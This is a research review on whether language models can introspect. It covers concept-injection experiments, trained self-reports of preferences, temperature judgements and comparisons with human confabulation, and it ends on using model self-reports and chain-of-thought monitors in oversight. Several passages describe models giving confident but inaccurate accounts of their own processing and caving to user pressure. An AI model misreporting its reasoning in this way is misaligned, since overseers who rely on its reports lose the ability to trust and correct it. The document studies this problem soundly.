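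| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer for naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Thirty control trials are not many, and Qwen's true false-positive rate could be nearly 10%. That is still far below its detection rate.

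A more serious worry is that injection makes a model answer yes to anything resembling the experimenter's question. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with plain factual questions, but more with questions that copied the format of the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at those better layers, it answered yes to the original question more often than to any of the control questions. A bias towards yes therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the 53.9%.

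The bias toward saying yes may fully explain the results in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the injection question with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and concluded that stronger injections increased the tendency to say yes but not sensitivity to the injection. One solution is to avoid yes-or-no questions. In a test by Hahami and colleagues, described in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the model has to say which of several sentences the researchers altered, so a tendency to say yes can't help.

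Qwen's wrong guesses suggest that it often failed to identify the injected concept even partly. If it had partly recognised the concept, its mistakes should have been related, such as "toast" for "bread". Instead, it guessed "apple" about three times in four. Qwen also gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word without any injection. Llama doesn't share this tendency, but "apple" was its most common wrong guess too, and nobody has explained why.

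Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- When the researchers edited the conversation so that the model had already said the injected word for no reason, correct naming rose by up to 18 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often at the middle and later layers.
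- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

The model seems to detect the injection early. It produces the right word later, if at all, perhaps because the continuing injection eventually pushes it into writing that word.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which explanations come from whatever seems plausible afterwards. The comparison fits Qwen's guesses well, since someone who knew its tendency to guess "apple" could have predicted most of its errors without any access to its activations, just as observers in 1977 reproduced the subjects' mistakes. It fits the signal itself less well, because Qwen could detect that something unusual was happening in its processing but was usually wrong about the content, which nearly reverses Nisbett and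 Wilson's distinction between content and process.

The signal also depends partly on the concept, even if the model can't identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports detection rates of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments" in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. "Content-agnostic" therefore describes what the models can report better than it describes what triggers detection.

### An odd state or an altered one

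Singh and colleagues say that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own states, such as that one of them has changed.

They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule could detect injections reliably, using activations that no reader of the text can see, but it would not be introspecting, just as a smoke alarm is not.

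Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the text is the same with or without an injection. To test the second, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. They called this the "gaslight" condition. A model that is only sensitive to odd states should react to both manipulations, whereas one that monitors its activations for tampering should distinguish them.

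When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified the manipulated prompts as injections. This is weak evidence against the models, since neither choice was correct. The researchers then added the option of a manipulated prompt. Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B also detected injections in the simpler test but failed the test with three options.

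The result shows that these models can't reliably identify the *source* of an odd state, though they may still notice the state. A person can feel strange without knowing whether a fever or a new medicine is to blame. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could fail to identify the source. They conclude only that success in the original test can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an internal change counts as introspection as long as the report meets Lindsey's criteria. The two sides mostly agree about what the models did but disagree about how much "introspection" should require.

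Singh and colleagues' other finding is more damaging because it concerns tests that fail even the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues had shown a model sentences labelled according to its own activations, then asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. Many of the sentences described good or bad actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". The model could therefore succeed by judging whether the actions were good or bad, without consulting its activations. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on a direction in the activations unrelated to morality, accuracy fell almost to the level the model would reach by always giving the more common label.

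They also trained simple classifiers that were given only the input words, before the network had processed them. The classifiers matched or beat the models on another version of Ji-An's task and on a task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to predict how strongly it held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. On the second task, the models were right 42–54% of the time and the classifiers 50–57%, although the classifiers were given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The models therefore showed no advantage over what were in effect outside observers with very little information.

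Similar doubts apply to claims that models can *control* their activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) borrowed a method from brain research in which people learn to raise a score computed from their brain activity without knowing what it measures. Four open models had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times, and after each repetition they received a score computed from their activations. The score could reflect, for example, how positively the model represented the sentence. Because the text never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing its activations.

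The models showed no reliable control. On the sentiment test, positivity rose over the session whether the researchers rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Lindsey found that models represent "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums while writing something else, but Aoki and colleagues' models were not told the target and had to discover it.

### Signals that models do not report

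A model that denies an injection may still carry signs of having detected it. Lederman and Mahowald looked for these signs with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. In trials where the models had answered no, the probability ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the final layers. Injection lowered the same ratio on ordinary questions with the answer no, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the rise.

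*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal under a stricter procedure. The researchers injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the question. Because the earlier text was also fixed, the model could detect the injection only through traces in its stored activations.

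By default, the probability that the model reported an injection was 0.3% with one and 0.2% without. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states and summarising Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without. Filler text of the same length had little effect on this version of the question, so the document's content mattered.

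The same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. Qwen did not need an accurate description of the experiment, since it did about as well when it was wrongly told that the researchers had fine-tuned it. Injection also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. The effect on the injection question was larger than this under the best prompt but smaller under several others.

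The traces in Qwen's activations included information about which concept the researchers had injected. When the model had to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine, its internal probabilities under the best prompt almost always favoured the right answer for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the injected concept persists, not that the model recognises it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Grassi and colleagues faced a similar problem with people whose pupils widened at swaps they didn't report.

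Some internal states seem to go unreported no matter how researchers ask about them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain into a language model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still read it from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, however, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

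### How a report comes about

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected concepts to two groups of features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular things. "Gate" features push the model towards answering no and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" respond to injections. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers tend to suppress the same gates, and once the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer yes.

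The researchers tested this account by intervening on the gates. Restoring the gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed values into a run with no injection made the model falsely report an injection up to 25% of the time. Restoring the gates had much less effect on naming. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim of detection, restoring the gates lowered the rate at which it named the concept from 58% to 46%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect injections and name the injected concepts by largely separate means.

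The circuit is more elaborate than Singh and colleagues' rule about the size of activations, but it could be the same kind of alarm. Many features combine to produce a "yes", but that doesn't show that any of them represents a change in the model's state.

Training seems to affect both whether a model detects an injection and whether it reports one. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo, another open model, first detected injections reliably when developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The subject of those pairs hardly mattered, so the model did not need examples about introspection. Other parts of training seem to suppress reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose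 from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts at the same time as they learn to refuse requests.

Two studies from October 2026 examined models trained to report their internal states. Such training can make a model's reports accurate without making them depend on those states. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the text is in French. A model could report the neuron's activity correctly by recognising French, and it would give the same report if someone switched the neuron off. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypass.

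Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training often produces reports that match an internal state without depending on it. They trained small models to report the activity of a single neuron, among other signals. The reports closely matched the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value with another number, the reports often did not match the new value, and for neurons in later layers they were usually no better than chance. Including replaced values in the training largely solved the problem and also improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not transfer to neurons or layers the models hadn't practised on, so they had not learned a general ability to report their internal states.

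Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reused the fictional characters with planted preferences from earlier work by Plunkett and colleagues. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices already followed the planted preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). The correlation between reports and choices later rose to 0.83, though the researchers had trained the model only to choose.

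They then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one model in each pair reporting accurately and the other inaccurately. For each model they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, with 0.08. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause, which is difficult to establish from behaviour alone.

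The scores overlapped too much to certify any individual model. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", which reach the right answer through an unrelated process. Bortolotti worried about the same case in people. High similarity is also ambiguous, since a model might look up the same stored preference for both tasks without observing its own decision.

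Researchers may have to check reports against internal causes, because readable descriptions of activations can also mislead. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

### A brain recording during choice blindness

The closest human experiment combined choice blindness with live recording of brain activity. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) showed 30 people an overlaid face and spiral and let them choose which to focus on for five seconds. The two images faded in and out of visual noise at opposite times, so each produced a distinguishable rhythm in the brain. A computer worked out from scalp electrodes which image the person was attending to.

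The screen then showed the person what they had supposedly chosen. This feedback matched the computer's reading on 75% of trials and was the opposite on the rest. On half of the trials, people reported which image they had really chosen and rated their confidence. For each person, the analysis covered 120 trials with matching feedback and 120 with false feedback. The researchers counted a report as a confabulation if it agreed with the false feedback instead of the brain recording.

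Brain activity still influenced people's reports during these episodes, but the false feedback influenced them more. People were more confident when they confabulated than when they resisted the feedback and reported correctly. Confident confabulations were most common when the brain signal was weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence with outside cues, and rely mostly on the cues when the internal evidence is poor.

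The recording is less reliable as ground truth than a card the experimenter has hidden. In a training phase where the researchers told people which image to watch, the computer identified the image correctly 78.1% of the time. If it did as well in the main experiment, the feedback would have shown people their real choice on roughly 26 of each person's 120 "false" trials. Someone who confidently agreed with it would have been telling the truth but would have counted as confabulating. The computer is also most likely to misclassify weak signals, so these errors would create some of the pattern the study found, though we can't tell from this how much.

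Lindsey ran a comparable experiment on Claude. He edited a conversation so that the model appeared to have answered with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the "bread" vector into its activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations and not just on how odd the word looked. However, the injection could simply have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, so the model may not have been checking an intention.

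Both experiments show a person or model combining an internal state with an outside cue to decide what it chose or intended. But Rebouillat and colleagues could falsify only the cue and had to read the internal state as it was, whereas Lindsey could falsify both. Rebouillat's participants also reported an ordinary act of attention, while a model in a concept injection experiment has to detect a disturbance unlike anything in its normal use. A model's failure to report an injection is therefore not equivalent to a person's failure to report what they were looking at.

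A closer match would be to inject one concept, tell the model it was another, and ask which it had detected and how sure it was. Researchers could vary the strength of the injection to see whether models, like people, become most confident in the false cue when the internal evidence is weak. They would also know exactly what they had injected, so decoding errors would not be a concern.

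## Whether human self-knowledge is a fair baseline

People and models both give false accounts of themselves, and writers on AI often mention the human failures when they discuss those of models. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes evidence that models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced their answers, then adds that "humans do something similar". The comparison is accurate, but it supports less than it may seem to.

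### "People confabulate too"

The remark supports the claim that a model's false reports do not prove it incapable of introspection, but it does not show that models' accounts of themselves deserve about as much trust as people's.

If false reports ruled out introspection in models, they would rule it out in people too. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about how an item's position affected their choices, yet Morris and colleagues found that people could describe their choices better than observers who had watched every one. Evidently a person can know some causes of their behaviour and invent others, and a model might do the same. Claude's false claim to have carried the 1 shows that it could not report how it had added two numbers, but it doesn't show that Claude can never report anything about its processing.

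Trust in a speaker should depend on how often the speaker is wrong, so knowing that people also confabulate is not enough to judge a model's explanations. Two witnesses may both make mistakes, one in 5% of cases and the other in 60%. The human error rate also varies widely with the question. In studies, people were good at reporting how much they cared about the size of a home but very bad at reporting how a stocking's position on a table affected their choice. A model's explanation that is only as reliable as a shopper's denial that position mattered deserves very little trust.

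*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) treats the human research as a warning about models. If people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, a convincing reason is weak evidence of how anyone decided. The paper argues that models inherit this problem and may make it worse because they write so well. It cites work in which readers sometimes preferred models' explanations to those of paid online workers. The paper would credit a model with generating a rationale, but not with explaining its decision.

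*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a system built to produce plausible text will systematically produce coherent explanations of its behaviour that have no basis in what caused it. "Systematically" seems too strong, since models can report randomly chosen preferences fairly accurately. But the argument gives a reason to expect people and models to go wrong on different questions, so the human error rate may not apply to models.

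### One task, two kinds of subject

The attribute-weight task is probably the closest researchers have come to giving people and models the same test of self-knowledge. In both the human and model versions, researchers compare the weights a subject reports with the weights that best explain its choices. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that their trained models are about as accurate as people, but the two versions differ in almost every detail.

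| | People (Morris and colleagues) | Models (Plunkett and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes per choice | 9 | 5 |
| Preferences | The person's own | A fictional character's, learned from 50 example choices |
| Earlier choices the subject could recall | 100, just made | None in the conversation |
| Reports | One per person | Average of 10 per character |
| Scoring | One correlation per person, then an average | One correlation across all characters |
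| Subjects' score | Homes 0.80 and 0.86, films 0.57 | 0.54 and 0.50, rising to 0.74 and 0.75 after training in reporting |
| Outsiders' score | Homes about 0.63, films about 0.32 | 0.10 and −0.01 |
| What the outsiders had seen | All the subject's choices | None of the choices |

The number of attributes does not by itself make either version harder. People had nine weights to report, but the many who chose homes by a single attribute only had to name it. The models had no such shortcut, because each character had five random weights.

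People also had an advantage in reporting their own preferences. Someone choosing a home has probably had the same tastes for years, may have discussed them, and shares many of them with other people. General knowledge of what buyers like doesn't help a model report that Macbeth loves low ceilings. The models' native preferences are closer to the human case, and GPT-4o scored 0.46 on those before it was trained in reporting. But they were still the model's ideas about what fictional characters would like.

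People could also infer their decision weights from the choices they had just made. The models' only record of the example choices was the change that training had made to the network, and they could not review it as a person might recall the last ten minutes.

The comparison also depends on how the scores are combined. A correlation for one person ignores scale, so someone whose only non-zero weight is 100 gets a perfect score for reporting it as 10. A single correlation across many people or characters would penalise such differences. Morris and colleagues also fitted one regression to all their participants, which is closer to what Plunkett and colleagues did, though not the same statistic. The standardised coefficients were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. The trained models' 0.74 and 0.75 look at least as good as those human figures, but slightly worse than 0.80 and 0.86.

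### Why the margin over an outsider is more useful

Most of these differences affect an outsider's score too. Common tastes are easier to report and also easier to guess. A person who cares about only one attribute can name it easily, but anyone watching can probably spot it. Errors in estimating the actual weights lower both scores. Subtracting the outsider's score from the subject's therefore removes much of what makes one version of the task easier than another:

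homes: 0.80 − 0.63 = 0.17

films: 0.57 − 0.32 = 0.25

People's advantage over observers in knowing how they make choices is larger for films than for homes. The raw correlations suggest that people know more about how they choose homes, but much of that knowledge is also apparent to an observer.

The same subtraction for GPT-4o gives 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44, far more than the human margins, but the comparison is uneven. The human observers had seen everything, while the outsider here was the original GPT-4o, which had never seen the character's choices. The 0.44 therefore measures how much the model had learned about the characters, not how much more it knew than an informed outsider would.

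In Plunkett and colleagues' results, the correlation between the planted weights and the weights GPT-4o went on to use was 0.84. An outsider who knew the planted weights and repeated them would therefore have scored 0.84, giving the model a margin of 0.54 − 0.84 = −0.30, or −0.10 after it was trained in reporting. An outsider who had seen only the 50 example choices would probably score between 0.10 and 0.84. Without that outsider's score, we can't tell whether GPT-4o's margin was larger than people's, smaller, or negative.

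The margin has its own weakness, which is that an outsider who scores 0.95 leaves almost no room for the subject to do better. One remedy is to divide the margin by the room that was left:

(subject − outsider) / (1 − outsider)

This gives 0.46 for homes and 0.37 for films, so homes again score higher. Morris and colleagues instead measured how much of the variation in the weights the reports explained. People's own reports explained twice as much as observers' reports for homes, and five times as much for films. People beat the observers on every measure, but the size of their advantage depends on the formula, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

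### What human research can and can't provide

Methods from human research transfer to models better than the scores do. Steyvers and Peters show that the same statistics can describe how well confidence tracks accuracy in people and in models. Researchers can also measure confidence without speech. Rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly, and researchers treat the wait as a measure of confidence, much as they treat a model's token probabilities. Models also interpret words such as "likely" roughly as people do on average, which makes confidence expressed in words easier to compare.

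Psychologists also know many ways for a subject to seem introspective without being so. Singh and colleagues cite the finding that people may predict whether they will remember something by how familiar it seems. They also point to a long dispute over whether animals monitor their own uncertainty or just respond to difficult stimuli. Progress in that dispute eventually required neural as well as behavioural evidence. These lessons are useful for testing models even if people do not know themselves well.

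A human baseline is also appealing because few readers can interpret a correlation of 0.54, but most have some idea of how well people know themselves. That idea may be wrong, however. Decision scientists greatly underestimated people's accuracy on the homes task, so even specialists could misunderstand a claim that a model is "as accurate as a person".

There is also no single human level of self-knowledge for a model to match. Accuracy varied widely between people in Morris and colleagues' study, and detection of swaps varied just as much between versions of the face experiment. Researchers also dispute what some of the human results measure, as Grassi and colleagues' work on unreported swaps shows. Someone could therefore make the same model look better or worse than people by choosing a different human study for comparison.

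Training on human writing creates a problem that most human experiments don't have. A person may be mistaken about how they wrote a poem, but a model can also give a standard account of how poets work. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, describes this as part of what philosophers call the gaming problem, in which a model can pass a test that relies on what it says by reproducing patterns in human text. An online essay, *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, replies in part that if a model develops states that work somewhat like human ones, human words may be a sensible way to describe them, and that simulating people may be how training produces such states. This could be true, but a fluent description would sound the same whether or not the model had such states, so researchers still need to alter the states and see whether the description changes.

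Copies of a model are also more likely to share errors than people are. Suppose people and models are both wrong about themselves 10% of the time. If a thousand people make their errors independently, about a hundred of them will be wrong about any given question, and the majority will be right. A thousand copies of one model may nearly all be wrong about the same tenth of the questions. People's errors are not fully independent either, since Nisbett and Wilson's subjects shared mistaken theories about what had influenced them, but people don't share a single trained network. An average error rate is therefore a less informative measure of the risk when millions of people rely on one model.

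Self-reports from people and models are subject to different pressures. A participant in an experiment may want to look sensible or avoid a fuss. Training can reward a model for sounding certain. Both can make self-reports less accurate, but not necessarily about the same things or to the same extent.

### Advantages of models as subjects

In some ways, models are much better experimental subjects than people. Someone who has described their preferences will remember the description and may repeat it to be consistent. But a researcher can ask a model the same question in ten separate conversations, as Plunkett and colleagues did, without any answer influencing another.

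Resets would also solve a problem in choice blindness research. People who catch one swap start looking for others, so only the first swap is a clean test. Researchers can reset a model after each swap and so run the first swap thousands of times. They could also ask one copy how much weight it gives each factor before it makes any choices, and ask an identical copy after it has chosen, to test whether making the choices adds anything to what it can report. They can also change a model's activations directly.

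Tests on a model are easy to repeat, but this can be misleading. Running one model a thousand times measures a single subject very precisely, which is different from testing a thousand subjects. Resetting the model between runs also removes the kind of memories people normally use to understand themselves, and a model may do badly partly for that reason.

Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model can receive another's conversation history and continue as if it had written it. Experimenters can therefore easily give an outside observer exactly the same text as the subject, but this also raises the question of whose states a self-report describes.

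### The sampling-temperature dispute

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" account on which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. They reject Gemini's story about composing its elephant poem, since the model was probably imitating human writers. But they accept some of its reports about its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. If a model gives a token the score z, the probability of picking it is proportional to

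exp(z / T)

where T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the highest-scoring token almost always wins. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens have more of a chance. People have no such setting, so a model can't report its own by copying what people say about theirs.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". In both cases, the temperature affected the sentence, which led the model to the right answer. Comșa and Shanahan offered these cases to clarify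 the concept, not to measure accuracy, and acknowledged that the model was sometimes wrong.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

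They then tested the idea on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked for factual, "crazy" or ordinary sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second study, models judged their own sentences and one another's. Their accuracy was no better than chance in either case, and no better for their own sentences than for other models'.

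These results count against the temperature reports even on the lightweight account, which requires accuracy. They do not quite refute the original cases, though. Two-thirds of the prompts specified a writing style, which hid most of the evidence Gemini had relied on, and Comșa and Shanahan had chosen a model whose style varied a lot with temperature. But the tie between models and outsiders is informative, because both scored so low that a model with private knowledge of its temperature would have had plenty of room to do better.

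Temperature may also be especially hard for a model to detect from the inside. The software applies it after the model has scored the possible tokens, so the model would have to compare the tokens that appeared with the scores it had given them. Failure to do this is weak evidence about whether models can report other states.

### How much to require

Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any process using the same amount of compute or less. Comparing compute may be difficult in practice, and they concede that the definition may need to exclude trivial cases, such as a shortcut for reading the value of one neuron. Aoki and colleagues use a simpler rule, which requires that the model's internal states contain the answer and that an outsider who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably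 work it out.

Singh and colleagues describe several philosophical theories of how people know their own minds. On some, people learn about their minds through an inner sense or through thoughts about their mental states. On others, they understand themselves by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people, or find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. The lightweight account deliberately follows the inferential view. If that view is right, expecting a model to do more than interpret its own behaviour may seem to hold it unfairly to a higher standard than people.

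But people do seem to meet Song and colleagues' standard on some tasks. Participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues and Jameson and colleagues did better than observers who had watched them. They may have been making inferences, but they had evidence that the observers lacked, such as a half-remembered answer. It is therefore not a double standard to require an advantage over outsiders of language models, though it might be one to require an inner sense, since nobody has shown that people have one.

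*Introspection in LLMs*, a proposal published online, draws a similar lesson from human confabulation. It requires a close connection between a state and the report of it, so it excludes cases where people explain themselves from general beliefs about what causes behaviour. On this approach, a report must do more than sound right to count as introspection, whether it comes from a person or a model.

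Zakharova argues that even an accurate self-report with the right cause would not be enough for introspection. Her most basic objection is that there is nobody to do the introspecting. Different computers may process successive parts of a conversation, and nothing links them the way memory and psychological continuity link the moments of a person's life. She compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which may read like introspection even though the character does not exist.

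The experiments can't settle whether a model is a subject in this sense. But introspection may not require much continuity. A patient with severe amnesia may be wrong about the decade and still be able to report being in pain. Many tests of models also take place within a single response, as Comșa and Shanahan intended theirs to, so they depend less on a self that lasts across the conversation.

Zakharova's second argument is easier to test. A person who feels pain may be wrong about its cause but can't sensibly wonder whether the pain is someone else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model judging its temperature from a sentence has no such immunity, because another model could have written the sentence. Concept injection is different, since the altered activations belong to the model that is answering. But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report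 an injection in another model as in itself. Steyvers and Peters also cite evidence that models are worse than people at separating a speaker's beliefs from their own. These findings support her argument for the models tested so far, but they do not show that a model could never pass such tests.

Choice blindness does not show that people lack this immunity. Someone who defends the wrong photograph is mistaken about which face they chose, but not about who made the choice.

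Zakharova's last objection is that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so self-monitoring isn't sufficient for introspection. Singh and colleagues make much the same point with their example of a rule that prints a warning whenever activations exceed a threshold. This is a strong objection to the lightweight account, but it doesn't establish what else a system would need in order to introspect.

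### Whether models have any metacognition

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) compares human judgment with text generation in seven stages. It concludes that at the stage where people check their confidence and errors, models have only "forced confidence and hallucination". It describes a model as taking a random walk through likely words, with nothing inside it to distinguish a true continuation from a false one.

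Models do often behave this way, but at least some have internal signs of their errors. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.78, well above chance. Claude's internal signal for familiar names is another example.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) provides evidence that some of this information is specific to each model. The study tested whether a model's own internal representations predicted the correctness of its answers better than other models' representations did. At first the two performed about equally well, apparently because the models mostly got the same questions right. On questions where one model was right and another was wrong, a model's own representations were better predictors for factual knowledge but not for mathematics.

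Moran and Whiting found nearly the reverse in what models *say* about their abilities, with an advantage only in mathematics. The two results are compatible, because the advantage in mathematics seems to have come from written attempts that anyone could have read. For factual questions, a model may contain information about its own knowledge that it doesn't use in its reports. That would be more self-related information than the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues allows, but the fact that researchers can read a signal from a model's activations doesn't mean that the model reads it too.

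Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that models may have genuine introspective abilities and might surpass people. One objection they consider is that models often deny having an inner life. These denials are poor evidence against introspection, because suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse made it much better at reporting injected concepts. But the claim that models surpass people remains speculative, since nobody has yet shown a model with a larger advantage over equally informed outsiders than people have on the same task.

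### A fairer version of the test

Researchers could adapt the attribute-weight task to make that comparison. A fair version would need to meet several conditions:

- **The same preferences to learn.** People and models could both learn an invented character's random tastes from the same examples, then make new choices on the character's behalf. A second version could use the subjects' own preferences.
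- **The same access to earlier choices.** Each subject could report once with its choices in view and once without them. For people, the second report would have to come after a delay of perhaps a week.
- **Observers with matching information.** An observer should see the examples the subject learned from and the choices it went on to make. For a model, the observers should include a near-copy, so that a difference in ability or design can't explain the result.
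- **Similar practice and rewards.** If the model trains on correct reports, the people and the observers need feedback too.
- **Scoring that everyone fixes in advance.** The results should include the spread of human scores and not just the average, and each model should count as one subject however many times it runs.

The second condition matters most for planted preferences, because a subject that has forgotten its choices can still describe the character. The informative cases are those where its choices depart from the character's tastes. If Macbeth loves low ceilings but the subject, choosing for him, gives them too little weight, an observer who has seen only the training examples will miss this. A subject that reports the lower weight without reviewing its choices has learned something about itself as well as about Macbeth.

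## What the comparison implies for using model self-reports in oversight

Developers already rely on model self-reports in several ways, although they can't run a full comparison with an outside observer every time they need to decide whether to believe a model. They ask an AI agent why it did something unexpected, use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check, and may ask a model how it would behave before giving it a new task. They also read a model's chain of thought, often with help from a second model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical setup in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

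A model writes its chain of thought to work on a problem, not to describe itself. The text becomes a self-report when an overseer reads it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### When an eyewitness's confidence is informative

Eyewitness research offers a human example of a self-report that is worth a good deal under some conditions and very little under others. Many psychologists used to tell courts that a witness's confidence had little to do with accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this is wrong about the confidence a witness expresses at a first, properly run line-up. They drew on experiments with staged crimes, in which the researchers knew who the culprit was, and looked at the following share for each level of confidence:

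accuracy = guilty suspects identified / (guilty suspects identified + innocent suspects identified)

The formula leaves out witnesses who pick a filler (someone in the line-up other than the suspect), because the police already know that fillers are innocent. When witnesses were highly confident, accuracy was well above 90%. Wixted and Wells call the conditions for this accuracy "pristine", and each condition has a rough equivalent for a model.

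| Condition for a line-up | Equivalent when questioning a model |
|---|---|
| There is only one suspect, and everyone else is a known innocent | Include answers that are known to be false, so that guessing shows up as errors |
| The suspect does not stand out | Word the question so that it doesn't point to the expected answer |
| The police warn that the culprit may be absent | Offer "none of these" as an acceptable answer |
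| The officer running the line-up does not know who the suspect is | Have someone who doesn't know the right answer ask the questions and score the replies |
| The witness states their confidence at once | Use the first answer in a fresh conversation, before anyone reacts to it |

The last condition matters because a witness's confidence changes after an identification. The law professor Brandon Garrett read the trial records of 161 people who were misidentified by eyewitnesses and later cleared by DNA evidence. In 57% of the cases, the witness said at trial that they had not been certain at first. Even hearing "Good, you identified the suspect" can make a mistaken witness more confident. Models are at least as easy to influence, since most of the models in Wu's study gave in when a user told them that the other response was better. A researcher can't restore a witness's original memory,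 but can start again with a fresh copy of a model.

The third condition would have prevented some misleading results with concept injection. Models had seemed to recognise injected thoughts, but they did badly once Singh and colleagues added a third possible answer.

These procedures carry over to models better than the accuracy figure does. We know that high confidence is a good sign in witnesses because researchers have compared it with the truth in many experiments, and someone would have to do the same for each model and type of question. Several models may also be confident about the same wrong answer, because different models tend to treat the same questions as hard. Even in people, confidence is a poorer guide when a witness says the culprit isn't in the line-up. When an overseer asks a model whether anything is wrong, most answers will similarly be that nothing is.

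### How often a chain of thought leaves out the cause

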